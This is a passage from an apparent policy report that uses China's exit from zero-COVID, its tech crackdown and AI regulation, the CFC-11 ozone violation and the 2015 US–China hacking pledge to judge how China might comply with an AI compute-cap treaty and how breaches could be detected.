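About 90% of the population had completed a first course of vaccination by 28 November, but only 65.8% of people aged 80 and over had, according to the State Council's *Vaccination action plan to target elderly* (2022). Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reported that booster coverage in that age group rose only from 38% in July to 40% in November. The government launched its drive to vaccinate the elderly on 29 November, eight days before it dropped the controls.

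Official figures make the preparations look better than they were. China CDC's *COVID-19 Clinical and Surveillance Data* (2023) reports booster coverage of 92.2% for people over 60, but that is a percentage only of those who had finished their first course and were due a booster. Reported intensive care capacity rose from 4 beds per 100,000 people on 22 November to 10 on 9 December, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Hospitals probably could not have found trained staff for so many new beds in 17 days. Later in December, patients in Hebei province were lying on hospital floors.

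China CDC's chief epidemiologist estimated that the virus infected about 80% of the population within six weeks. The official count is about 81,000 deaths between 9 December and 30 January, but it covers only deaths in hospital. Other researchers have estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy*, reviewed four national estimates:

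| Method | Population and period | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Online searches for mourning and funeral terms | All ages, December–February | 0.71 million |
| Obituaries of academics | Urban residents, December–January | 0.92 million |
| Survey asking about deaths in the family | All ages, December–January | 1.35 million |
| Obituaries and online searches | Aged 30 and over, December–January | 1.87 million |

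All four estimates are rough. The highest has a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 4.43 million, and Fung and colleagues rate all four as having a high risk of bias.

Two local studies used death registers. In one Shanghai district, 20,990 people died between 7 December and 23 February, 174% more than the roughly 7,650 expected. In a Shanghai town, deaths were 154% above the expected number. National estimates imply increases of between 32% and 144%, so the local results support the higher estimates. But Shanghai has an unusually old population, and the district's baseline came mostly from the zero-COVID years, when fewer people than usual may have died.

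Many people would have died in any exit from zero-COVID. The Associated Press cites modelling and scientists' estimates that better vaccination and stocks of antivirals could have prevented 200,000 to 300,000 of the deaths, which is a better measure of the harm done by haste and lack of preparation than the total. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic using online mourning and funeral search volume*, the source of the lowest estimate above, estimates that the policy saved about 1.48 million lives while it lasted, or 767,000 after subtracting the deaths in the exit wave.

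### What an outsider could have known

| Date in 2022 | Public signal | Days before 7 December | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 October | *People's Daily* defends the policy three days running | 56–58 | No change after the congress |
| 1 November | Online rumour of a "Reopening Committee" | 36 | Reopening in March 2023 |
| 11 November | The 20 measures | 26 | Gradual easing |
| 22 November | The cabinet's pandemic task force says the policy will not change | 15 | No change |
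| 27 November | Goldman Sachs forecast | 10 | Reopening most likely between April and June 2023 |
| 28 November | *People's Daily* commentary omits "zero-COVID" | 9 | A change of policy at the top |
| 29–30 November | Vaccination drive for the elderly; a vice premier speaks of a "new situation" | 7–8 | Substantial easing soon |

Official statements were a poor guide to when the controls would end. Zhuang, in *China gives clearest sign yet it will stick with zero-Covid strategy*, reasonably read the October commentaries as evidence that the controls would outlast the congress. The rumour of 1 November was more accurate. It named Wang Huning as the committee's head and March 2023 as the target for reopening. Chinese shares gained $450 billion in two days, Fortune (2022) reported, and Zhu and colleagues later found that Wang had been leading talks on reopening. But anyone who fully believed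 the rumour would still have expected another four months of controls.

The notice that introduced the 20 measures denied twice that the government was relaxing controls or opening up. It also ordered more critical care beds, drug stocks and booster shots. *Full Text & Analysis*, in the newsletter Pekingnology, recognised these as preparations for a possible opening but warned readers not to believe in any particular date. Even after the protests began, Goldman Sachs gave only a 30% chance of reopening before April and about a 60% chance from April to June (ForexLive, 2022), though it did mention the risk of a "disorderly" exit.

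A careful observer could therefore have known by mid-November that the policy was loosening, but had little more than a week's warning of its sudden end. There were earlier signs in local finances. Zheng notes growing reports throughout the second half of 2022 that local governments were failing to pay testing companies and quarantine hotels. These reports showed that the policy was becoming unaffordable, though not when it would end. Foreign governments trying to judge how well an AI agreement is holding up might likewise learn more from the budgets and staffing of local regulators than from the leader's speeches.

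Xi abandoned zero-COVID even though he had personally identified himself with it, and he seems to have suffered little for doing so. State media stopped using the phrase without ever announcing that the policy was over. The leadership turned to reviving the economy, eased its pressure on technology firms in the same period, and by February 2023 was calling the exit a miracle in human history. Weeks's theory of audience costs would predict roughly this outcome for a leader whose colleagues cannot easily punish a change of course.

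But no foreign government had relied on zero-COVID. Xi broke no promise to another state by ending it, and no treaty required him to give notice, so the episode can't show whether the threat of foreign retaliation would have slowed the decision. The pressures would also differ, because lockdowns kept millions of people from working or leaving home, while a compute cap would mostly frustrate AI companies, the officials who had promised growth from them, and perhaps the army.

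## China's changing control of its technology and AI companies since 2017

When Xi's government gave up zero-COVID at the end of 2022, it was also winding down a two-year crackdown on technology companies. Its treatment of those companies is probably the closest guide to how it would enforce a cap on AI, because many of the same agencies and firms would be involved. Since 2017 the agencies have gone from leaving the companies alone to punishing them and back again. Xi led the country throughout, so a change of leader can't explain these changes in policy.

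### Four periods of policy

In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divided Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Economic growth | Policy | Leading agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Fines, investigations, first binding AI rules | Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) |
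| Late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules, support for industry | Cyberspace Administration and the state planning agency |
| Since early 2025 | Weak | A push to use AI across the economy, alongside new controls | Unclear |

The first period began with a national plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Cities competed to attract AI companies with subsidies, and Chinese startups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. By 2020 Chinese firms dominated the facial recognition market, and many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the US government restricted exports of advanced chips, Chinese leaders realised that their country was behind, and they loosened the rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek restored their confidence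 in January 2025 with its R1 model.

The Carnegie Endowment argues that Beijing tightens control when its technology and economy look strong, and loosens it when they look weak. The economic part of this explanation fits the dates poorly. Growth was healthy in the first period, when regulation was light, and the crackdown began in 2020, when the first lockdowns had cut growth to 2.3%. Beijing's view of its technological position fits better, but with only four periods to compare, many other explanations would also fit, including Xi's growing personal power and the approach of the party's centenary in 2021.

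If China's policy depends on how confident it is in its technology, it would be most tempted to relax a cap on AI when it thought it was falling behind, much as states that are losing power are more likely to leave international organisations. Each of the three completed periods of tighter or looser control lasted between two and three years, so if the pattern continued, a ten-year treaty would have to last through about four such periods.

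Since 2025 China's AI companies have looked strong while its economy has looked weak. The government has urged hospitals, factories and local officials to adopt AI, but it has also tightened its control over the people who build it. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors who want to meet DeepSeek's managers, some DeepSeek staff have reportedly surrendered their passports, and the government has told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

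### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The crackdown's first big target was Ant Group, a payments and lending company controlled by Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba. Ant was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, valuing the company at $320 billion, more than JPMorgan Chase. In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the authorities stopped the sale.

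In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June, against the advice of Chinese regulators. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration announced a cybersecurity investigation, and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By the end of the year Didi had said it would leave the New York exchange, and in July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined it about $1.2 billion. In July 2021 the government also barred private tutoring companies that taught school subjects from making a profit, which wrecked an industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

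China's big internet companies lost well over $1 trillion in market value between their peaks and late 2022, though rising interest rates and the pandemic account for part of the fall. The government then began to reassure the companies it had punished. Didi's app returned to the app stores in January 2023, and in February 2025 Xi met leading business figures, including Ma.

The government's reassurance changed how agencies treated the companies much more than it changed the law. Ma still had to give up control of Ant, and strict new data laws stayed in force. State investors kept "golden shares" in some social media companies. These are tiny stakes that come with a board seat and can include a veto over mergers or share sales.

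China's central bank began tightening its rules for financial technology companies in 2018, after scandals at two private financial groups, and issued stricter drafts in the summer of 2020. Ant's investors could have predicted tougher regulation of the company by reading those drafts carefully, but it would have been much harder to predict that the authorities would stop the share sale only two days before trading, or that the regulatory campaign would spread to taxis and tutoring.

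### Why the agencies overshot

In a 2024 interview with The Wire China, Angela Zhang, a legal scholar and author of *High Wire*, a book about the crackdown, explained why Chinese regulators tend to do too little and then too much. Officials answer to their superiors, so they watch closely for signs of what the leadership wants. For most of the 2010s, the leadership wanted internet companies to grow. Agencies therefore treated Alibaba leniently, despite complaints from competitors such as JD.com, and let through mergers whose legal structure was doubtful.

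In late 2020 the leadership signalled that it wanted the companies brought under control. An agency that held back could look disloyal and lose authority to the other agencies, which were all using the campaign to expand their powers. No court or legislature was likely to stop an agency that went too far, and the companies put up little resistance. So several agencies each did more than they needed to, and nobody was responsible for assessing the combined damage.

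The government eased its control of technology companies when the damage became too large for the leadership to ignore. Investment had fallen sharply and few new competitors were entering the market. Agencies then became timid. In December 2023 the video games regulator published draft rules. Lawyers had already seen earlier versions, but investors reacted so badly that, in Zhang's view, any agency would now have to be extremely cautious.

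Zhang argues that regulators had legitimate reasons to act in each case, and rejects the common view that the party simply set out to attack private business. Chan and Zhao, discussed earlier, blame sudden changes in Chinese policy on leaders who hear about problems too late. On Zhang's account, policy can also change suddenly because officials compete to act on the leadership's concerns, even when those concerns are reasonable.

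This suggests that agencies would enforce a compute cap strictly, perhaps excessively, while it was new and Xi had recently endorsed it. If Xi later began to talk mainly about growth, that might encourage agencies to stop looking hard for violations, even if no one repealed the rule or ordered them to stop. A foreign government that only read the regulations would miss this lapse in enforcement.

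### The same swings in AI rules

The Cyberspace Administration wrote China's first binding AI rules during the crackdown. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They required companies to let users switch off personalised feeds and to "actively transmit positive energy", though the second requirement was too vague to enforce. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or altered media, followed in January 2023 and required watermarks.

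In April 2023 the agency published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required companies to guarantee that all their training data and model outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars held meetings and published articles proposing changes, and technology companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version came out in July with many of those changes. The planning agency, whose main concern is economic growth, was now the second signatory, and the order of signatures on a Chinese regulation indicates how much influence each agency has.

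Zhang read the softer text as a signal to regulators that the leadership now wanted AI to grow, and regulators seem to have understood it that way. Within two weeks of the rules taking effect in August, they had approved 11 companies' services, and by the spring of 2024 they had not investigated any firm for data violations under the rules. The Carnegie Endowment still considers the rules highly burdensome, so the loosening began from a very strict starting point.

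The rewriting took only three months, which shows how quickly a Chinese AI rule can change. But the process was unusually open for China, and it replaced an impossible requirement with one that companies could meet. A partner in an AI treaty might prefer a government that softens a bad rule after complaints to one that enforces it fiercely and then abandons it.

Plans for a general AI law have been more erratic. The cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law to submit to the legislature. In its 2025 plan, the cabinet dropped the draft and promised only to advance legislation for AI's sound development, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan pointed out in an article quoted by the newsletter Geopolitechs. In its 2026 plan, published in May, the cabinet called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity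 legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislature's own plan, published the same day, was less urgent. Under that plan, officials were to research and draft AI legislation, and deliberation would depend on circumstances.

On 3 November 2026, an official of China's planning agency again promised to speed up a comprehensive AI law, along with safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no such law.

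Some Chinese scholars think this sequence is deliberate. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that China makes narrow rules for urgent problems first and will write a unified law when it understands the technology and its uses well enough. That describes the rules of 2022 and 2023 fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the cabinet listed a draft law for two years, dropped it and then asked for faster work on one. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the delay to the government's turn towards growth, which seems more likely.

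### Yearly campaigns against AI misuse

Chinese regulators also enforce AI rules through campaigns. The Cyberspace Administration has for years run campaigns called Qinglang, or "clear and bright", to clean up the internet. It launched its first campaign specifically against AI misuse on 30 April 2025 and a longer one on 30 April 2026.

| Campaign | Targets of the first phase | Targets of the second phase |
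|---|---|---|
| 2025, three months | Illegal AI products, missing labels on AI-generated content | Impersonation, rumours, false information, pornography |
| 2026, four months | Unregistered models, weak safety review, unsafe or poisoned training data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, coordinated fake accounts |

The targets for 2025 come from China Daily (2025) and those for 2026 from MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). "Poisoned" data is material planted to make a model misbehave. A month-long clean-up before the Spring Festival holiday in February 2026 also targeted AI misuse (Jiang, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, 2026).

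The 2026 campaign was much bigger than the 2025 one. In the first phase in 2025, officials took down or corrected more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 pieces of content and penalised 3,700 accounts, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). In the first phase in 2026, they dealt with more than 14,000 products, 6 million pieces of content and 26,000 accounts, and removed nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). By early September, they had dealt with another 5.61 million pieces of content, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps in the second phase, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

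These are counts of official actions and don't measure how many violations remained. Officials may have been stricter in 2026, but they also had far more AI products to inspect, and the campaign covered more kinds of misconduct. The totals would be high whether the rules were working well or companies had ignored them for the rest of the year.

Neither campaign's listed targets included severe risks from frontier models, such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. The first phase of the 2026 campaign came closest, when officials checked whether companies had registered their models and could screen out dangerous content. In the official summary, they praised the AI company MiniMax for blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software.

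The second phase was almost entirely about content. 每日经济新闻's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reproduces the regulator's seven groups of example cases. They include accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels with absurd plots, faked disaster footage, swapped celebrities' faces into vulgar dances, and made disturbing cartoons for children. The last group covers apps whose AI characters produced sexual material.

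The campaigns are weak evidence about how China would enforce a limit on AI training. They show that the Cyberspace Administration can mobilise its provincial offices and every large platform within weeks. But much of the work was finding forbidden material on public websites, and a hidden cluster of chips would be far harder to find.

These cases offer a rough test of Zhang's theory. In 2024 Zhang predicted that regulators would leave large AI companies alone, though they might prosecute individuals who made deepfakes. The seven groups of cases name only individual accounts and lesser-known apps, while Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's products appear in the same announcement as examples of good cooperation. That fits the prediction, although large companies also have lawyers and moderators who keep them out of trouble.

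### The steadier filing system

Behind the campaigns there is a routine system that has changed much less. It has three parts, which the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* sets out for local companies:

- A company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion must file details with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of offering the service. It describes the algorithm and includes its own safety assessment.
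- A company that offers the public a generative AI model with similar influence needs a security assessment too. The provincial office passes the application up to the national regulator, which publishes the models it accepts.
- A company that builds a service on someone else's accepted model only has to register it.

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes rules that developed over several years, unlike the sudden halt to Ant's share sale. Around 2017 the party began to worry that Toutiao, a news app run by algorithms, was weakening the party's control over what people read. Over the next three years regulators tried temporary fixes and asked policy analysts and technical institutes to study the options. In 2020 a magazine article reported that delivery apps were pushing drivers to take dangerous risks. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year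 the draft rules included protections for such workers. Companies also influenced the rules, persuading officials to say "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes". Xi set the general direction but doesn't appear to have been involved in writing the rules.

Officials created the algorithm registry during the crackdown, kept it when they softened the generative AI rules, and were still using it in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the regulator accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The total reached 346 by March 2025. Another 72 services and 49 applications completed the filing process in March and April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. At that pace, more than 400 services would complete it each year.

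This is fairly good evidence that Chinese AI regulation is more stable than one would think from the headlines. The agency has trained staff, companies know the procedure, and rules that many people helped write have more defenders than an order from top leaders. Foreign governments might reasonably trust a safety rule more if it came through this slow process and the ordinary filing offices enforced it.

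But the rising totals partly reflect how many products companies want to launch, and the system has never faced serious opposition. Companies tolerate it because they get permission to sell a product at the end. Officials like it because it lets them check how models answer politically sensitive questions, which has been a strong focus of their audits. A compute cap would offer neither benefit, and it would stop companies from building their most valuable products in order to prevent harms that no Chinese AI campaign has yet targeted.

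The filing rules also leave out most of what a cap would cover. The final 2023 text applies only to services offered to the public, so a company can train a very large model and use it internally without filing. A Chinese government that signed a compute cap would need new rules and inspectors for data centres, which would have no record of surviving a change in the leadership's priorities. The comprehensive law could provide some of these rules, since the cabinet's plan also calls for legislation on computing power, but by early November 2026 the government had only promised to speed up drafting.

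## China's pollution campaigns and the banned gas CFC-11

China's AI rules contain no commitments to other countries, but some of its environmental rules carry out a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, governments agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. According to their reports to a UN secretariat, production had ended everywhere by the start of 2010. From about 2013, however, factories in eastern China were very probably making CFC-11 again. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and the atmosphere, calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

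### Tracing the gas

CFC-11 has no natural sources. It still leaks from old foam in buildings and refrigerators, but those leaks should shrink over time, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster after 2010. It fell more slowly instead. NOAA and the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, which together sample the air at 13 remote sites, both measured the slowdown.

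A simple calculation shows how the concentration reveals the emissions. Ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere destroys a little under 2% of the world's CFC-11 each year, so the concentration would fall at that rate if nobody emitted any. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 0.4% a year, according to NOAA (2021). Emissions must therefore have been replacing more than three-quarters of the gas that the light destroyed. (The full models also allow for changes in the winds, which affect how much of the gas reaches the upper atmosphere.)

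The remote stations could show that CFC-11 emissions had risen, but not where. Locating the source took stations close enough to catch polluted air before it mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. Two were close enough, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Their readings spike when plumes from nearby industrial regions pass over, and Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reported that the spikes grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia picked up nothing unusual.

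To find the source, researchers separated the spikes from the normal background. They then used weather records to simulate where the air in each plume had been over the previous days, and adjusted a map of possible emissions until the simulated spikes matched the measured ones. The results pointed to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The region had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

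In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers explain that they could not have traced the emissions if the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, or in India, Russia or most of Africa. "I think we got lucky this time," Stephen Montzka, the NOAA scientist who led the original discovery, told Science News. Nobody has located the source of the remaining emissions.

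### The crackdown and the fall in emissions

Montzka's team announced the rise in May 2018, and a second team traced much of it to China a year later, according to *Atmospheric measurements of CFC-11 through most of 2019*. In between, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the New York Times reported that Chinese foam makers were still using the gas. Chinese authorities began inspecting factories in late 2018, before the second team published. At treaty meetings in 2018 and 2019, China reported arrests, seizures and demolished plants, according to the University of Bristol, whose scientists worked on the tracing.

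NOAA's estimates show how far emissions then fell. They are in gigagrams, each equal to 1,000 tonnes.

| Period | Eastern China, per year | World, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 56 ± 10 |
| 2014–2017 (world: 2014–2018) | 15 ± 4 | 70 ± 10 |
| 2018 | Between the 2014–2017 and 2019 levels | About the 2014–2017 level |
| 2019 | 5 ± 1 | 52 ± 10 |

Eastern China's emissions fell by two-thirds, which accounts for about 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global fall. Scientists outside the two teams also credited the Chinese government. A.R. Ravishankara of Colorado State University told Science News that the effect of China's action was visible in the atmosphere.

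But the publicity may not be the only cause of the regional fall, which seems to have started early. Producers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and usually make a related gas, CFC-12, in the same process. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that illegal production was already declining during 2017 and 2018 and that some factories may have stopped before May 2018. Scientists had discussed the odd readings at conferences in 2016, so Chinese officials could have heard about them before the public did. A nationwide drive against industrial pollution in 2016 and 2017 may also have shut some of the plants incidentally, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

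The violation looks like a lapse in enforcement. Nothing suggests that China's leaders ordered it, and they had little to gain. Foam makers had a clearer motive, because the first generation of legal substitutes became scarcer when limits on those gases took effect in 2013, and some firms may not have wanted to pay for the next generation. If so, a new restriction led firms to break an older one. The same could happen under an AI treaty if, for example, a tighter limit on renting chips abroad pushed companies to train larger models secretly at home.

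China punished offenders and closed plants, as one would hope after a genuine lapse. But its inspectors reported finding very small amounts of banned gases compared with what air measurements implied. Most producers may have shut down or hidden their stock before the inspectors arrived, the inspectors may have missed them, or officials may have under-reported what they found. Foreign governments could tell from air measurements that the problem had shrunk, but they never got a full explanation of who had made the gas or how much.

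Much of that gas has yet to escape. NOAA estimates that products in eastern China, mostly insulating foam, held about 75 gigagrams of extra CFC-11 in 2019, with a range of 46 to 112. That is equal to 15 years of the region's emissions at the 2019 rate, and the gas will leak out over decades. Trained AI models would pose a similar problem. A crackdown could shut a data centre that broke a compute cap, but the company might already have copied the model elsewhere, and the copy would not run out over time as the gas does.

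### Whether the fall lasted

Campaigns in China often wear off, so the years after 2019 matter more than the first drop in emissions. The evidence for those years is thinner but encouraging. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* reported that a later UN assessment found the rogue emissions from China had fallen back to the expected level. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found that emissions of CFC-12, a related gas, kept falling. This is indirect evidence about CFC-11, but a factory that restarted production would probably have released both gases. Ma and colleagues also note that measurements of CFC-12 emissions from China had been notably lacking after 2020, so a relapse could have gone unnoticed for several years.

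Even readings from good stations are sometimes too uncertain to show who is responsible. Global emissions of HCFC-141b, a substitute for CFC-11 in foam, rose again between 2017 and 2021. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* used the Gosan readings to estimate eastern China's share of the rise up to 2020. The best estimate was about a third, but the uncertainty was so large that the region could have caused all of the increase or none of it. The rise in CFC-11 was easier to trace because it was large and legal production had ended.

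Monitoring also needs steady funding. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The parties to an AI treaty could similarly be tempted to cut monitoring budgets after a few quiet years, and a government that had lost interest in the treaty would then find it easiest to cheat.

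### Campaigns and routine enforcement together

The CFC-11 crackdown followed a much larger change in how China polices factories. Until the mid-2000s, local officials mostly ignored pollution from businesses that brought in revenue, apart from short campaigns every few years. In the mid-2010s Beijing gave pollution more weight in officials' performance targets, and a new environmental law took effect in 2015. In 2016 and 2017 the government sent teams around the country to look for violations. These Central Environmental Inspections led to a twentyfold increase in enforcement activity.

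Campaigns in Chinese cities grew alongside routine enforcement, rather than being replaced by it, as the agencies became more capable. The evidence comes from yearbooks describing the environmental work of 283 city governments between 2009 and 2017. The records cover inspections, fines, other penalties and factory closures. A drive counts as a campaign only if it lasted no more than a year. All four kinds of campaign action increased from 2015 and jumped between 2016 and 2017, even without counting the central inspections. Routine enforcement reached similar levels.

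Cities with more routine enforcement generally also had more campaigns, so the divide was not simply between rich cities using routine enforcement and poor ones using campaigns. This pattern may partly reflect size, since a large industrial city has more factories to inspect and close. In seven of the nine years, at least a fifth of the cities used both methods.

Like the totals from the AI campaigns, the yearbooks record what officials did, not whether factories polluted less. Interviews with 35 business representatives between 2015 and 2021 give a better idea of how firms responded, though firms facing new costs would probably complain under any system.

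One factory in southern China survived a campaign that shut many of the city's recycling plants. It could afford pollution equipment, so the owner bought some, which is roughly what a regulator would want. The local government still told the factory to stop production, at first for ten days, then for one week a month, and eventually for two days out of every three. The factory lost orders, which made it harder to pay for running the equipment. The owner was thinking of moving to Southeast Asia.

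In the late 2010s, officials in Jiangsu province also shut chemical factories every few months to reduce smog or clear the sky for political events. They closed whole areas at once, including plants that met the standards. In 2019 a group of large foreign companies complained publicly that their better records had earned them nothing. They added that stopping a furnace suddenly can force a plant to burn off a large amount of gas, so obeying a shutdown order could increase emissions. After a deadly explosion at a Jiangsu chemical plant that year, the authorities went further and threatened to close an entire industrial park if any factory in it committed a major violation.

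Some factories in northern China used the weeks of forced closure to repair their machines, then produced and polluted more than usual once officials had moved on. Rebounding in this way became harder after the mid-2010s, when an anti-corruption drive made local officials more reluctant to protect favoured firms. The rebound can therefore be reduced, but this took sustained pressure on officials as well as factories.

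### Why a campaign gives firms weak reasons to comply

Suppose pollution equipment costs a factory 1 million yuan a year, and a factory without it has a 40% chance of a 3-million-yuan fine. The expected fine is 1.2 million yuan, so the equipment is worth having. Now suppose a campaign also closes every factory in the area for a month, at a cost of 2 million yuan each. The owner loses that money with or without the equipment, so the campaign adds no reason to comply. It may even discourage compliance, because an owner who expects more closures will hesitate to spend money on a factory that might not survive them.

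From the Chinese reports, the CFC-11 crackdown seems to have come closer to hitting only violators, since the authorities arrested people and demolished plants that made a banned product. Foam makers that had switched to legal gases would have gained, because the crackdown removed competitors that used cheaper materials. A demolished plant is also harder to restart than a paused one. These differences may help explain why CFC-11 emissions stayed down while other pollution returned after campaigns ended, although foreign scientists also kept sampling the air.

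Under a compute cap, the other parties should therefore watch how Beijing responds to a violation. If it switched off every large cluster in a province for two months, the immediate drop in computing would look impressive, but companies that had obeyed the cap would lose as much as those that hadn't. Once the clusters were back on, all of them would have reason to make up for lost time. Dismantling the offending cluster and penalising its owner would cause less disruption and probably deter more violations.

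The CFC-11 case is still fairly good evidence that China's central government can correct a lapse quickly once outsiders expose it. Emissions were back to their earlier level within about a year of the first announcement. But the violation had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. Under the draft AI treaty described earlier, the parties would have held their first review conference two years before that evidence appeared. The ozone layer could tolerate the delay, since NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5% to the ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere, provided emissions stay down. But five years of undetected AI training could change which country leads the field.

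Beijing also gave up very little by enforcing the ban, because the gas had legal substitutes and no ministry considered foam makers essential to national power. If foreign exposure alerted leaders to an illegal AI training run, however, they might want to keep the resulting model, which could turn a lapse in enforcement into a secret breach by the government.

### Looking for a comparable trace of AI training

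CFC-11 was unusually easy to monitor from abroad. The gas drifted across the border, stayed in the air for decades, and had no natural sources to confuse the readings. Because legal production had ended, any increase was suspicious. The stations worked much like national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it can use without the observed state's permission.

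AI training has no known trace with all these properties. Its most obvious physical signs are electricity use and waste heat, which satellites can sometimes detect. But many legal activities also produce heat, including running AI models for customers, and a training run near the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would not produce much. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so a thousand of them would reach the limit in about 29 days. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could easily use.

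The chips are more like carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors might be able to tell from sales records that a thousand had gone missing. But unlike the chemical, chips don't leak into the air, and if a country made its own, inspectors would need it to share its records. A finished model's capabilities could also be a clue. If a Chinese company released a model far stronger than the cap should allow, other governments would demand an explanation. However, better training methods can also produce a stronger model with the same compute, and an army or intelligence agency could use a forbidden model without releasing it.

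Larger violations are easier to detect from their heat and electricity use. A run of 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the limit, would need about 100,000 of the same chips for a month and draw around 150 megawatts. A government would struggle to hide a site that size, though it might still claim that the chips were only serving customers. Runs just above the limit would be much harder to detect from outside, so the other parties would depend on inspectors, chip records or whistleblowers to catch them.

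## The 2015 promise between China and the United States on commercial hacking

For years, American officials and security companies accused Chinese hackers, some of them army officers, of breaking into foreign companies and stealing designs and business plans. In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama each promised that their governments would not steal in this way. This case resembles an AI agreement more closely than the ozone treaty does, because China's government could gain a great deal from stolen technology but little from illegal foam gas, and outsiders could rarely prove who had ordered the hacking.

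### What the two presidents agreed

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) give the promise in the same words. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage.

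The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. Either government could still hack the other's ministries and armed forces. It could even steal a company's designs if it wanted them for its army and not for a commercial rival. The word "knowingly" also meant that a government did not break the promise if its officers or contractors stole secrets on the side without its knowledge.

The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, set up a hotline and hold ministerial meetings twice a year. The agreement included no inspections, penalties or notice period. A government that broke the promise would therefore face little beyond embarrassment, unless the other side chose to retaliate.

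Obama had threatened sanctions before the two presidents announced the promise. In April 2015 he signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks, and by the end of August the press was reporting plans to use such sanctions against Chinese targets. On 16 September, nine days before the announcement, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

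Obama kept open the threat of sanctions. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said that they could apply to past as well as future thefts, and that the question now was whether actions would follow words. He also reported that Xi had declined to guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China. Obama accepted this, and asked only that the Chinese government sponsor no theft and act against any it learned of. That was reasonable, but it allowed Beijing to blame almost any intrusion on people acting without its approval.

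### The fall in intrusions

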